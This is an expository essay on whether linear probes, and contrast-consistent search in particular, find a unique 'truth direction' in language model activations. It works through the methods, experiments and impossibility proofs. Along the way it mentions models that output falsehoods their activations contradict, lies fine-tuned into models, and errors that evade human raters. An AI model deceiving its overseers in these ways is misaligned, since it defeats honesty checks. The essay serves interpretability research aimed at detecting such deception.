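# Non-uniqueness of truth-like directions in language model activations

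## Reading truth from a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In doing so, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token in the text. Researchers have found that a very simple classifier, given only one of these lists, can often correctly classify the statement the model has just processed as true or false.

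The classifier may be accurate because the model represents whether statements are true and the classifier has found that representation. Or it may be detecting something that correlates with truth on the statements tested, such as what most people believe or what a reliable source would write. High accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's honesty from its activations.

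### Activations, probes and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token while it processes a text. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, each activation has 5,120 entries. An experimenter has to choose which layer and token to read, and the choice can affect the results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave this model short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and read layer 15 at the closing full stop. They had found that swapping activations around that point changed whether the model went on to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. When they read the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together regardless of whether they were true.

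A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps large positive totals to nearly 1 and large negative ones to nearly 0. Since θ has as many entries as x, it is a vector in the same space, called the probe's direction. The product θ·x measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A truth direction is one that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones, among the statements tested.

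There are three common ways to find a truth direction. Logistic regression starts from statements that people have labelled true or false, and adjusts θ and b until p is high on the true ones and low on the false ones. The difference of means uses the same labels but subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Principal component analysis uses no labels. Its top component is the direction along which the activations vary most, so it gives a truth direction only where truth is the most salient feature, meaning the one that accounts for the largest share of the variation. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate along the top two components in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, on datasets they had built to vary in little besides truth. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features instead, such as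 whether they contained the token "eighty". The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means "true".

The three methods can find different directions. Consider an invented model whose activations have two entries. Truth moves the first entry up or down by 1, and the topic of the statement moves both entries together, up or down by 0.5. Two true statements are then at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and two false ones are at (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first entry's axis. Logistic regression converges to the direction (1, −1), because on separable data it approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Topic has no effect along this direction. The top principal component is tilted about 13 degrees from the first entry's axis, on the opposite side from the logistic regression direction. All three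 probes classify all four statements correctly, even though the first two directions are 45 degrees apart.

If the topic effect grows to 1.5, a true statement can land at (−0.5, −1.5), where logistic regression still labels it true but the other two label it false. Logistic regression looks like the better probe here, but a good classifier can be a different vector from a good description of the model's own representation. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means as a guess at the direction along which the model represents truth, because the tilt in logistic regression comes from the interfering topic. For data of the same kind as the training set, they put the tilt back in by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

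The labels used to train a probe are also a problem, because they record what the experimenter believes is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a two-way probe must classify every statement as "true" or "false", including statements about places or people that never appeared in the model's training data. For those statements, the probe can only generalise from the experimenter's labels.

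### Why a text predictor might represent truth

During its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text, without labels for which sentences are true. It may still learn a truth feature, because such a feature would improve its predictions if true text tends to follow true text.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work this out in a miniature world. Each training example contains two facts, of the form "subject, attribute, subject, attribute". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A predictor that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one was right can only give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ. A predictor that checks the first fact can be certain when it was right, and spread its bets when it was wrong. With many possible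 attributes the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ)

bits per prediction. That is a full bit when half the examples are false, and about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is. Even the small saving was enough. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 batches a linear separation between true and false contexts appeared quite suddenly.

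Does real text behave like this? Ravfogel and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence, and I would not give them equal weight.

The first is a count over 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain each event was. Two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09 per cent of pairs against 0.044). But in annotation schemes of this kind, an event counts as certainly false when the article presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike was cancelled gets the same label as a mistaken one. The second is a more direct test, in which Llama-3-8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was lower by a factor of about 4.6 when the prompt began with two false sentences instead of two true ones.

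Joshi, Rando and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) by considering the sources of training text. Reliable publishers resemble one another in style and in the facts they repeat, so a model can learn to recognise them as a group and write as they do. In their test, fine-tuning the model Alpaca on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent. A probe could also predict modestly well, from the question alone, whether the model's answer would be truthful (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65 per cent). Because the model had not yet written the answer, the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

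Both arguments give good reason to expect a feature that correlates with truth, but no special reason to expect truth itself. In the toy setting of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject in training. A model of human text would improve its predictions just as much by tracking what certain kinds of sources tend to assert.

### Why not simply ask the model

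*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to read truth from a model without relying on its output. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. A chatbot trained for engagement may produce compelling falsehoods. If human raters reward answers that look true, the model may learn to output errors the raters cannot detect. These problems all come from the training objective, so a larger model would not necessarily be more truthful. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the correct answer in its activations while generating a wrong one.

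However, asking a model whether its own statements are truthful can work well. When Anthropic had models classify their statements this way, the average AUROC was 0.82, meaning that on average a model had an 82% chance of ranking a random lie and a random honest statement in the right order. The result held up for lies that developers had fine-tuned the model to tell. A probe therefore has to do better than asking, and it would be most useful for claims that people cannot check.

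Some claims have no truth labels to train a probe with. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and looks for a probe that confidently classifies one answer to a yes-or-no question as true and the other as false. They reasoned that few features besides truth would fit this pattern.

### Burns's four hypotheses

Few is not one, and Collin Burns, the paper's first author, was open about this. In December 2022 he set out how the method might extend to a future model, "GPT-n", that knows things no human does. He expected such a model to contain several truth-like features, meaning features that pass the consistency tests proposed for truth, whether or not they are truth. His plan for finding the right one rested on four hypotheses:

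1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It might be useful to compute whether a claim is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them, for instance by finding one, then searching for another that passes the same test but does not correlate with it, and so on.
3. One of the features on the list is whether the claim is actually true, as the model sees it.
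4. Researchers can pick that feature out from the others on the list without human labels.

If the first three hold, only a short list of candidates remains. Burns imagined one to three bits of missing information, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would make little difference. To support the fourth, he sketched a way to choose among them. On questions beyond human knowledge, a feature for "what a human would say" should stay near 50/50, while a feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. He put the chance that future models would represent truth in a suitably simple way, or that developers could easily make them do so, at roughly 75 to 80 per cent.

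All of this was a forecast. Burns cautioned that the paper does not show that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in current or future models, or that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true".

### Three ways of not being unique

The claim that truth directions are "not unique" can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. To distinguish them, suppose a model processes six statements in a conversation with a speaker who doubts most things, including the Moon landings.

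| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Asserted by the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water contains hydrogen. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two is larger than nine. | No | No | No |
| Cats are reptiles. | No | No | No |
| Humans use only ten per cent of their brains. | No | Yes | No |
| People have walked on the Moon. | Yes | Yes | No |

Two different vectors are equivalent directions if their probes give the same answers on the statements that matter. Two probes might both reproduce the "True" column on all six rows and still point 45 degrees apart, as in the two-entry model above. This is harmless for someone who only wants the answers, but it is a problem for someone who wants to identify the vector the model uses or change the model's behaviour by pushing along it. It also becomes a problem when the probes disagree on new statements.

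*Are there rival features?* Rival features pass the same test but give different answers on some statements. The three columns are rivals in this sense. A probe for any of them gets the first four rows right, so testing on statements like those cannot show which feature the probe has found. Requiring opposite verdicts for a statement and its negation does not help either, because all three columns flip under negation. Across all six rows, a probe for common belief or for the speaker's assertions would match the truth on five, so it could easily be mistaken for a slightly noisy truth probe.

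The remedy is to test on statements where the candidates differ. Marks and Tegmark did this for one rival, the plausibility of the text. On their Spanish–English translation statements, truth correlates strongly with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text (r = 0.95). With "not" inserted, the correlation reverses (r = −0.89). Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text classified truth well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation reverses, so their truth probes must track something besides plausibility. They acknowledge that they cannot do the same for "commonly believed", because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements, with none like the one about brains.

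In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built a real dataset with such rows. For Darwin and fourteen other historical personas, they wrote false statements the person would have accepted ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona 98 per cent of the time. Yet on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the falsehoods the persona would have accepted rose by only 0.05. This is evidence against the probe simply tracking whatever the current speaker would assert. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may still track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

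The table has no column for the model's own belief, and nobody could fill one in just by looking up the facts. If the model has absorbed the myth about brains, a probe for its belief should output "Yes" on that row, and scoring the probe against the truth would count this correct reading as an error. A perfect truth probe and a perfect belief probe would therefore give different outputs wherever the model's belief is false.

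Researchers who need a working definition of a model's beliefs usually start from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the answers the default assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that different beliefs may produce identical behaviour, in which case a behavioural definition is not enough by itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ask whether language models have beliefs at all, and argue that even if they do, the probing methods of the time were unlikely to find them. Evidence for belief would have to include how the model uses a feature, not only which statements the feature separates.

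## Contrast-consistent search and its first results

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) assumes that few features besides truth confidently classify the answers "Yes" and "No" to the same question in opposite ways. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass the same test, so the method's early successes need another explanation.

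### From unlabelled questions to a probe

The method starts with a list of questions without answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two answers can be any that are mutually exclusive. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative". The model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the activation at the last token of each.

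The texts behind these two activations differ in whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and in whether they are true. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give confident and opposite outputs on every pair, so CCS has to remove that difference first. It subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a text's position along some direction shifts by +3 if it ends in "Yes" and −3 if it ends in "No", and by a further +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. When the question is whether cats are mammals, the "Yes" text is at 4 and the "No" text is at −4. When the question is whether cats are reptiles, they are at 2 and −2. The "Yes" texts average 3 and the "No" texts average −3. Subtracting each group's mean leaves the mammal pair at 1 and −1 and the reptile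 pair at −1 and 1, so only the effect of truth remains.

The subtraction works this cleanly because "Yes" is the right answer to exactly half the questions. If it were right for nine in ten, the means would be 3.8 and −3.8, and the variance due to truth would fall from 1 to 0.36. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, which is impossible for questions that nobody can answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS may therefore depend on label information after all, and reports that unbalanced training sets can impair it.

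CCS then applies a linear probe of the usual form, p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), to both halves of each pair. Writing p⁺ for the verdict on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the verdict on the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two verdicts add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one verdict is close to 0.

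| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has zero consistency loss, and one that outputs 0 for every text has zero confidence loss. With both terms, a probe that always outputs the same number k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which reaches its minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4. To get a lower loss, the probe's output has to vary with the text.

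In the last two rows of the table, calling both halves false gives a much lower loss than calling both true, because the confidence term rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias, and correct it by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both rows then have a loss of 0.65, and among constant outputs, 0.4 and 0.6 tie for the lowest loss.

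Training begins from a random direction and adjusts θ and b over 1,000 passes through the data. Burns and colleagues did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For verdicts of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85, which is above 0.5 and so counts as "Yes".

### Which end means "true"

The loss cannot settle which side of 0.5 means "Yes". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every verdict p into 1 − p. Verdicts of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, the loss stays at 0.01, and the answer flips. (When two verdicts are not exact opposites, the original loss does differ between the signs, but only through its bias towards low numbers.)

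Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the probe's sign, scoring each set of predictions both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. This inflates the scores only slightly. On a test set of 400 questions, a classifier that guessed at random would average about 52 per cent instead of 50. But a user without labels would not know whether the probe detected truth or falsehood.

They also describe how the sign could, in principle, be fixed without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false too, and whichever side it lands on is the "false" side. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements along the same direction. Even then, it would not distinguish truth from a rival feature such as common belief, since people who reject a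 claim normally also reject any conjunction containing it.

### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting articles by topic, deciding whether one passage implies another, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a text. In most of the datasets, a "true" text is one that gives the right label to a passage, and few texts are simple factual statements like "Paris is in France". Each dataset supplied 1,000 examples (500 in one case), with 60 per cent used for training. Each example appeared in about nine wordings.

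The baseline was zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Some models favour one answer regardless of the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. This also uses the fact that the labels are balanced. Burns and colleagues trained logistic regression on the same activations with the correct labels to get a ceiling on performance.

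| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS scored 77.6 per cent and calibrated zero-shot scored 90.5 per cent.

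CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers, but most of that lead came from T5. Over the other four models, the lead was a little under 2 points. The result was still surprising because CCS was trained without labels. Its accuracy also varied less with wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. However, CCS trailed the supervised probe by more than 12 points, so the activations contained a good deal of information that it did not recover.

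Two further checks addressed simpler explanations. The first tested whether a probe had learned a quirk of one dataset, such as which label is usually right. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. The second tested whether CCS was indirectly recovering the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and placed the label in the middle of the prompt, where the output at the final token should carry little information about it. CCS reached 93.7 per cent on the Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6 per cent for answers computed from the outputs.

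Later tests of CCS have given mixed results. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. On simple statements about cities or Spanish translations, it scored about 99 per cent every time. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, it averaged 54 per cent, and on another dataset of that kind its accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 per cent depending on the starting point. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with a newer label-free method on harder material. CCS scored 63.0 per cent against the newer method's 90.9 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 67.0 against 77.0 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. These CCS scores are for the better sign and the best layer, which favours CCS.

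### The misleading prefix

None of this covers the case that motivated CCS, in which a model outputs something false while its activations represent the right answer. Burns and colleagues tried to create such a case by starting the prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, including that people in the United States live for 10 years, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and that there are 3 squigs in a bonk. A model that imitates its context should continue with wrong answers.

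For five of the six models, zero-shot accuracy changed by about 3 points or less, rising for two of them. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, it fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy on the same prompts rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

So a probe can recover correct labels from a model whose outputs have become less reliable, but this robustness seems to depend on where Burns and colleagues read the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The CCS result above comes from the encoder. A supervised probe on the same model was just as steady (89.8 per cent without the prefix and 90.1 with it). When Burns and colleagues ran CCS on the decoder instead, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, similar to the drop in the accuracy of the model's own answers.

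It is much less clear that UnifiedQA "knew better" than it answered. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledge that the unfamiliar format, not the falsehoods, may have lowered accuracy. They offer some evidence that the model was imitating the misleading prefix. On film reviews, its most probable outputs without that prefix were "positive" and "negative", but with it many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Yet a model that answers a question about sentiment with a number seems to have stopped doing the task, which is quite different from asserting the opposite of what it represents as true.

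The prefix also can't help distinguish truth from other properties a probe might track, such as what most readers would say. Nobody in the prefix has an opinion about the film being reviewed, and few people would be wrong about whether "I loved this movie" is positive. A probe for truth and a probe for what most readers would say should therefore give the same answers, with or without the prefix. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable way to do it.

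A probe that is steady under one prefix may still change under another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels to train a probe on plain factual questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly, but after a short exchange that declared it "opposite day" and included a few reversed answers, it scored wrong answers higher than right ones. They suggest that such a probe may track which answer the model treats as correct behaviour, which is normally also the factual answer. If UnifiedQA's prefix had caused the same reversal, CCS would have seemed to detect whatever answer the context calls for.

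### How much the consistency loss contributes

If the special structure of truth explained CCS's accuracy, a method without the consistency loss should do clearly worse. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with such a method. It subtracts the two centred activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component), and classifies each pair by whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. In the invented example above, the mammal pair has a difference of 2 and the reptile pair a difference of −2.

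This variant averaged 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS. In 2023 Scott Emmons pointed out how close the results were. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he found the variant roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning. This ratio slightly overstates the similarity, since random guessing would be 70 per cent as effective as CCS by the same measure. Measured from chance, the variant keeps about 95 per cent of CCS's advantage, so the loss still explains little of the performance.

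Farquhar and colleagues add that the two methods agree on more individual questions than independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. This is weaker evidence, because any two decent classifiers will tend to fail on the same hard questions. They also write that the principal-component method ignores the consistency structure entirely, and that goes too far. Let u and v be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Both average zero after centring, so the variance of their difference is

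Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The third adds to the total when the halves have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. Emmons's comparison therefore shows that the CCS loss adds little beyond maximizing the variance of the differences. Opposition between the halves may still matter, since it also increases that variance.

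However, the two criteria can favor different directions. Suppose that along one direction, one half of each pair is always at 1 and the other at −1, in either order, while along another direction each half is independently at 2 or −2. The differences have a variance of 4 along the first direction and 8 along the second. The principal-component method picks the second, even though the halves have the same sign along it half the time.

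Something like this may happen in real models. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the answer word, the variant matched CCS on most datasets. When they read activations at the full stop after it, the variant scored 51 to 56 per cent on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92 to 98. They think the variant probably found a direction with high overall variance. Emmons's finding therefore holds in the original paper's setting but not for every choice of token.

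Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two losses, on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent with the confidence loss alone, but dropped to between 60 and 70 per cent with the consistency loss alone. It hardly recovered when they fixed the length of θ and removed directions along which the data do not vary. These changes block the two ways in which a probe without the confidence loss can drift towards 0.5 for every text, which is the usual explanation for the drop.

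They argue that a direction along which the activations barely vary gives verdicts near 0.5 for every text, so the two verdicts for a pair add up to about 1 without distinguishing true from false. The confidence term steers the search away from such directions and towards those with high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). CCS therefore selects directions largely by salience, and its accuracy depends on truth being among the most salient differences between the halves of a pair.

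That condition can fail without anyone interfering. CCS did little better than chance on COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem searched for directions along which the two halves of each pair take opposite values, measured relative to the overall variation in the activations. The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second predicted the right answer with 70 per cent accuracy. The activations probably did represent truth, but sentiment was the more prominent contrast in these pairs.

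### Are the outputs probabilities?

The consistency loss treats the probe's outputs as probabilities, since it requires them to add up to 1. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, recommend dropping this interpretation. They first point out that p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which happens exactly when

θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

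where x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations. The bias b cancels, and so does the position of the pair as a whole. Verdicts of 0.97 and 0.95 produce the answer "Yes" even though the probe has called both halves almost certainly true. CCS can therefore classify questions accurately without putting true texts on one side of a boundary and false texts on the other, and Fry and colleagues show a case in which no such separation exists.

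They then replaced the loss with one that contains no probabilities:

L = λm − (1 − λ)d

Here d is the mean squared distance between the two halves along the direction, m is the mean square of their sum, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the method only maximises the distance, which makes it essentially the principal-component variant. At λ of 0.9 or more, where keeping the sum small matters most, it finds directions similar to those of CCS. Their cosine similarity with CCS directions averaged 0.63, compared with 0.78 between directions from repeated runs of CCS.

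Across Fry and colleagues' models and datasets, CCS averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy, the principal-component variant 73.1, and the new loss 75.6. Randomly chosen directions averaged 64. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ for the new loss, so its higher accuracy should not be credited to an unsupervised method. The principal-component variant required no such choice. It did better than CCS on three of the four sets of activations and worse on UnifiedQA's decoder. Fry and colleagues conclude, as Emmons had, that the contrast pairs drive the method's success.

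Their most direct evidence against interpreting the probe's outputs as probabilities comes from UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The probe on the encoder gave confident outputs and was right 52.3 per cent of the time. The probe on the decoder gave outputs clustered around 0.5 and was right 97.8 per cent of the time. UnifiedQA was trained on BoolQ, which may help explain the decoder probe's accuracy, but not why the less confident probe was so much more accurate.

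This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it matters for Burns's plan to distinguish the model's own view from a human's by each feature's confidence on questions beyond human knowledge. If a probe's outputs can be near 0.5 when it is almost always right and near 0 or 1 when it is no more accurate than chance, their confidence is a poor guide to whose view the probe tracks.

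## Proofs that consistency does not pick out truth

Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues contradict the assumption behind CCS that few features besides truth can pass its consistency test. Both theorems concern only the loss, so they hold for every model and every set of questions but do not show which probe training will find.

### Any feature of the questions will do

The first theorem states that for any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, some probe answers every question q with h(q) and has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible.

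To prove it, let the probe output h(q) on the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) on the "No" text. The consistency loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

Because h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss min(h, 1 − h)² is also zero. The averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))], which equals h.

Nothing in this proof connects h to the right answers. Suppose h is 1 if the question mentions cats and 0 if it doesn't.

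| Question | Right answer | Mentions cats | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is two larger than nine? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, and with its sign reversed it would get the other two right instead. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. The loss therefore gives no information about which of the 16 is correct.

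The probe in the table outputs 1 if the text mentions cats and ends in "Yes", or mentions no cats and ends in "No". A probe that only detected cats would output 1 on both halves of the first pair, for a loss of 2. A truth probe has the same structure as the probe in the table, with "the right answer is Yes" in place of "the question mentions cats". Subtracting the means doesn't help because it removes what all the "Yes" texts have in common, and only half of them mention cats, just as only half of them are true.

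A real CCS probe cannot output exactly 0 or 1, because the logistic function only approaches those values, but it can get arbitrarily close. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001.

### The same loss with any answers

The second theorem shows that for any probe p, even one with nonzero loss, and any rule g that assigns an answer to each question, some other probe p′ has the same loss as p and gives the answers in g. A defender of CCS therefore can't rely on the general argument that trained probes never reach zero loss and that the one for truth might still do best among imperfect probes.

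The construction goes question by question. Where p already gives the answer in g, keep both of its verdicts. Where it doesn't, subtract each verdict from 1. Farquhar and colleagues write this in one line with a continuous version of "exclusive or", a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a:

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g)

where f is p's answer to the question. The bracket is 0 if f and g agree, which leaves p unchanged, and 1 if they disagree, which turns p into 1 − p.

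Reversing a pair in this way does not change its consistency loss:

[(1 − p⁺) − (1 − (1 − p⁻))]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

It also turns the averaged answer p̃ into 1 − p̃, which is on the other side of 0.5. The remaining term is the confidence loss, and its original formula is a problem. For example, reversing verdicts of 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8.

| Verdicts | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original total | Symmetrised confidence loss | Symmetrised total |
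|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under the original loss, the reversed pair scores better than the pair it came from, so the two probes do not tie. The proof therefore uses the symmetrised loss from the paper's appendix, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Subtracting both verdicts from 1 only reorders these four numbers, so their minimum stays the same, which completes the proof.

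The theorem does not need this correction, because another construction works for both losses. Swapping the two verdicts, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.9, again changes the averaged answer from 0.85 to 0.15. Neither loss changes, because neither formula depends on which half of the pair has which verdict.

The proof has a small gap when p̃ is exactly 0.5, because 1 − p̃ is then also 0.5 and reversing the verdicts cannot change the answer. This happens whenever p⁺ = p⁻. For example, a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has p̃ = 0.5 on every question. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude such ties, but a trained probe that gives different probabilities to the two halves of each pair will meet it.

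### Can a linear probe fit arbitrary answers?

Both proofs allow the probe to be any function from texts to numbers. A CCS probe is far more limited, since it computes all its outputs from the activations with one direction and one constant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the rival probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

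We can describe each text in the cat probe example with two coordinates. The first is +1 if the text mentions cats and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The probe has to output 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs of points have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so no straight line can separate one pair from the other. A linear probe therefore needs another coordinate that combines the two properties. It is useful for a language model to compute whether a completed answer is right, but there is no obvious use in computing whether the "Yes" or "No" matches the presence of cats in the text.

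There is as much reason to expect a language model to compute whether a completed answer agrees with what most people believe as to expect it to compute whether the answer is true. Restricting probes to linear ones may exclude absurd features but still leave plausible alternatives to truth, such as this one.

It also excludes less than it seems to when training data are limited, because a linear probe can then use accidental differences between texts in place of the missing coordinate. The following derivation, which is not in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, gives a limit on the number of pairs for which a linear probe can fit arbitrary answers.

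Suppose there are n contrast pairs, with activations in d dimensions. Subtracting the mean of the "Yes" vectors from each of them makes them sum to zero, and the same holds for the "No" vectors. Assume the pairs are in general position, meaning that the 2n centered vectors satisfy no linear relations except those that follow from these two. They then span 2n − 2 dimensions, which requires 2n − 2 ≤ d.

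By linear algebra, some direction θ then puts the vectors at any chosen positions, as long as the "Yes" positions add up to zero and the "No" positions do too. Take any labelling that assigns the answer "Yes" to a of the n questions, where a is neither 0 nor n. For some positive number c, choose

θ·x⁺ = c(n − a) for questions labelled "Yes"

θ·x⁺ = −ca for questions labelled "No"

and in every pair let θ·x⁻ = −θ·x⁺. The "Yes" positions add up to a·c(n − a) − (n − a)·ca = 0, as required, and therefore so do the "No" positions. With the constant b set to 0, the two verdicts in each pair add up to exactly 1, so the consistency loss is zero. As c grows, one verdict approaches 1 and the other approaches 0, so the confidence loss goes to zero as well.

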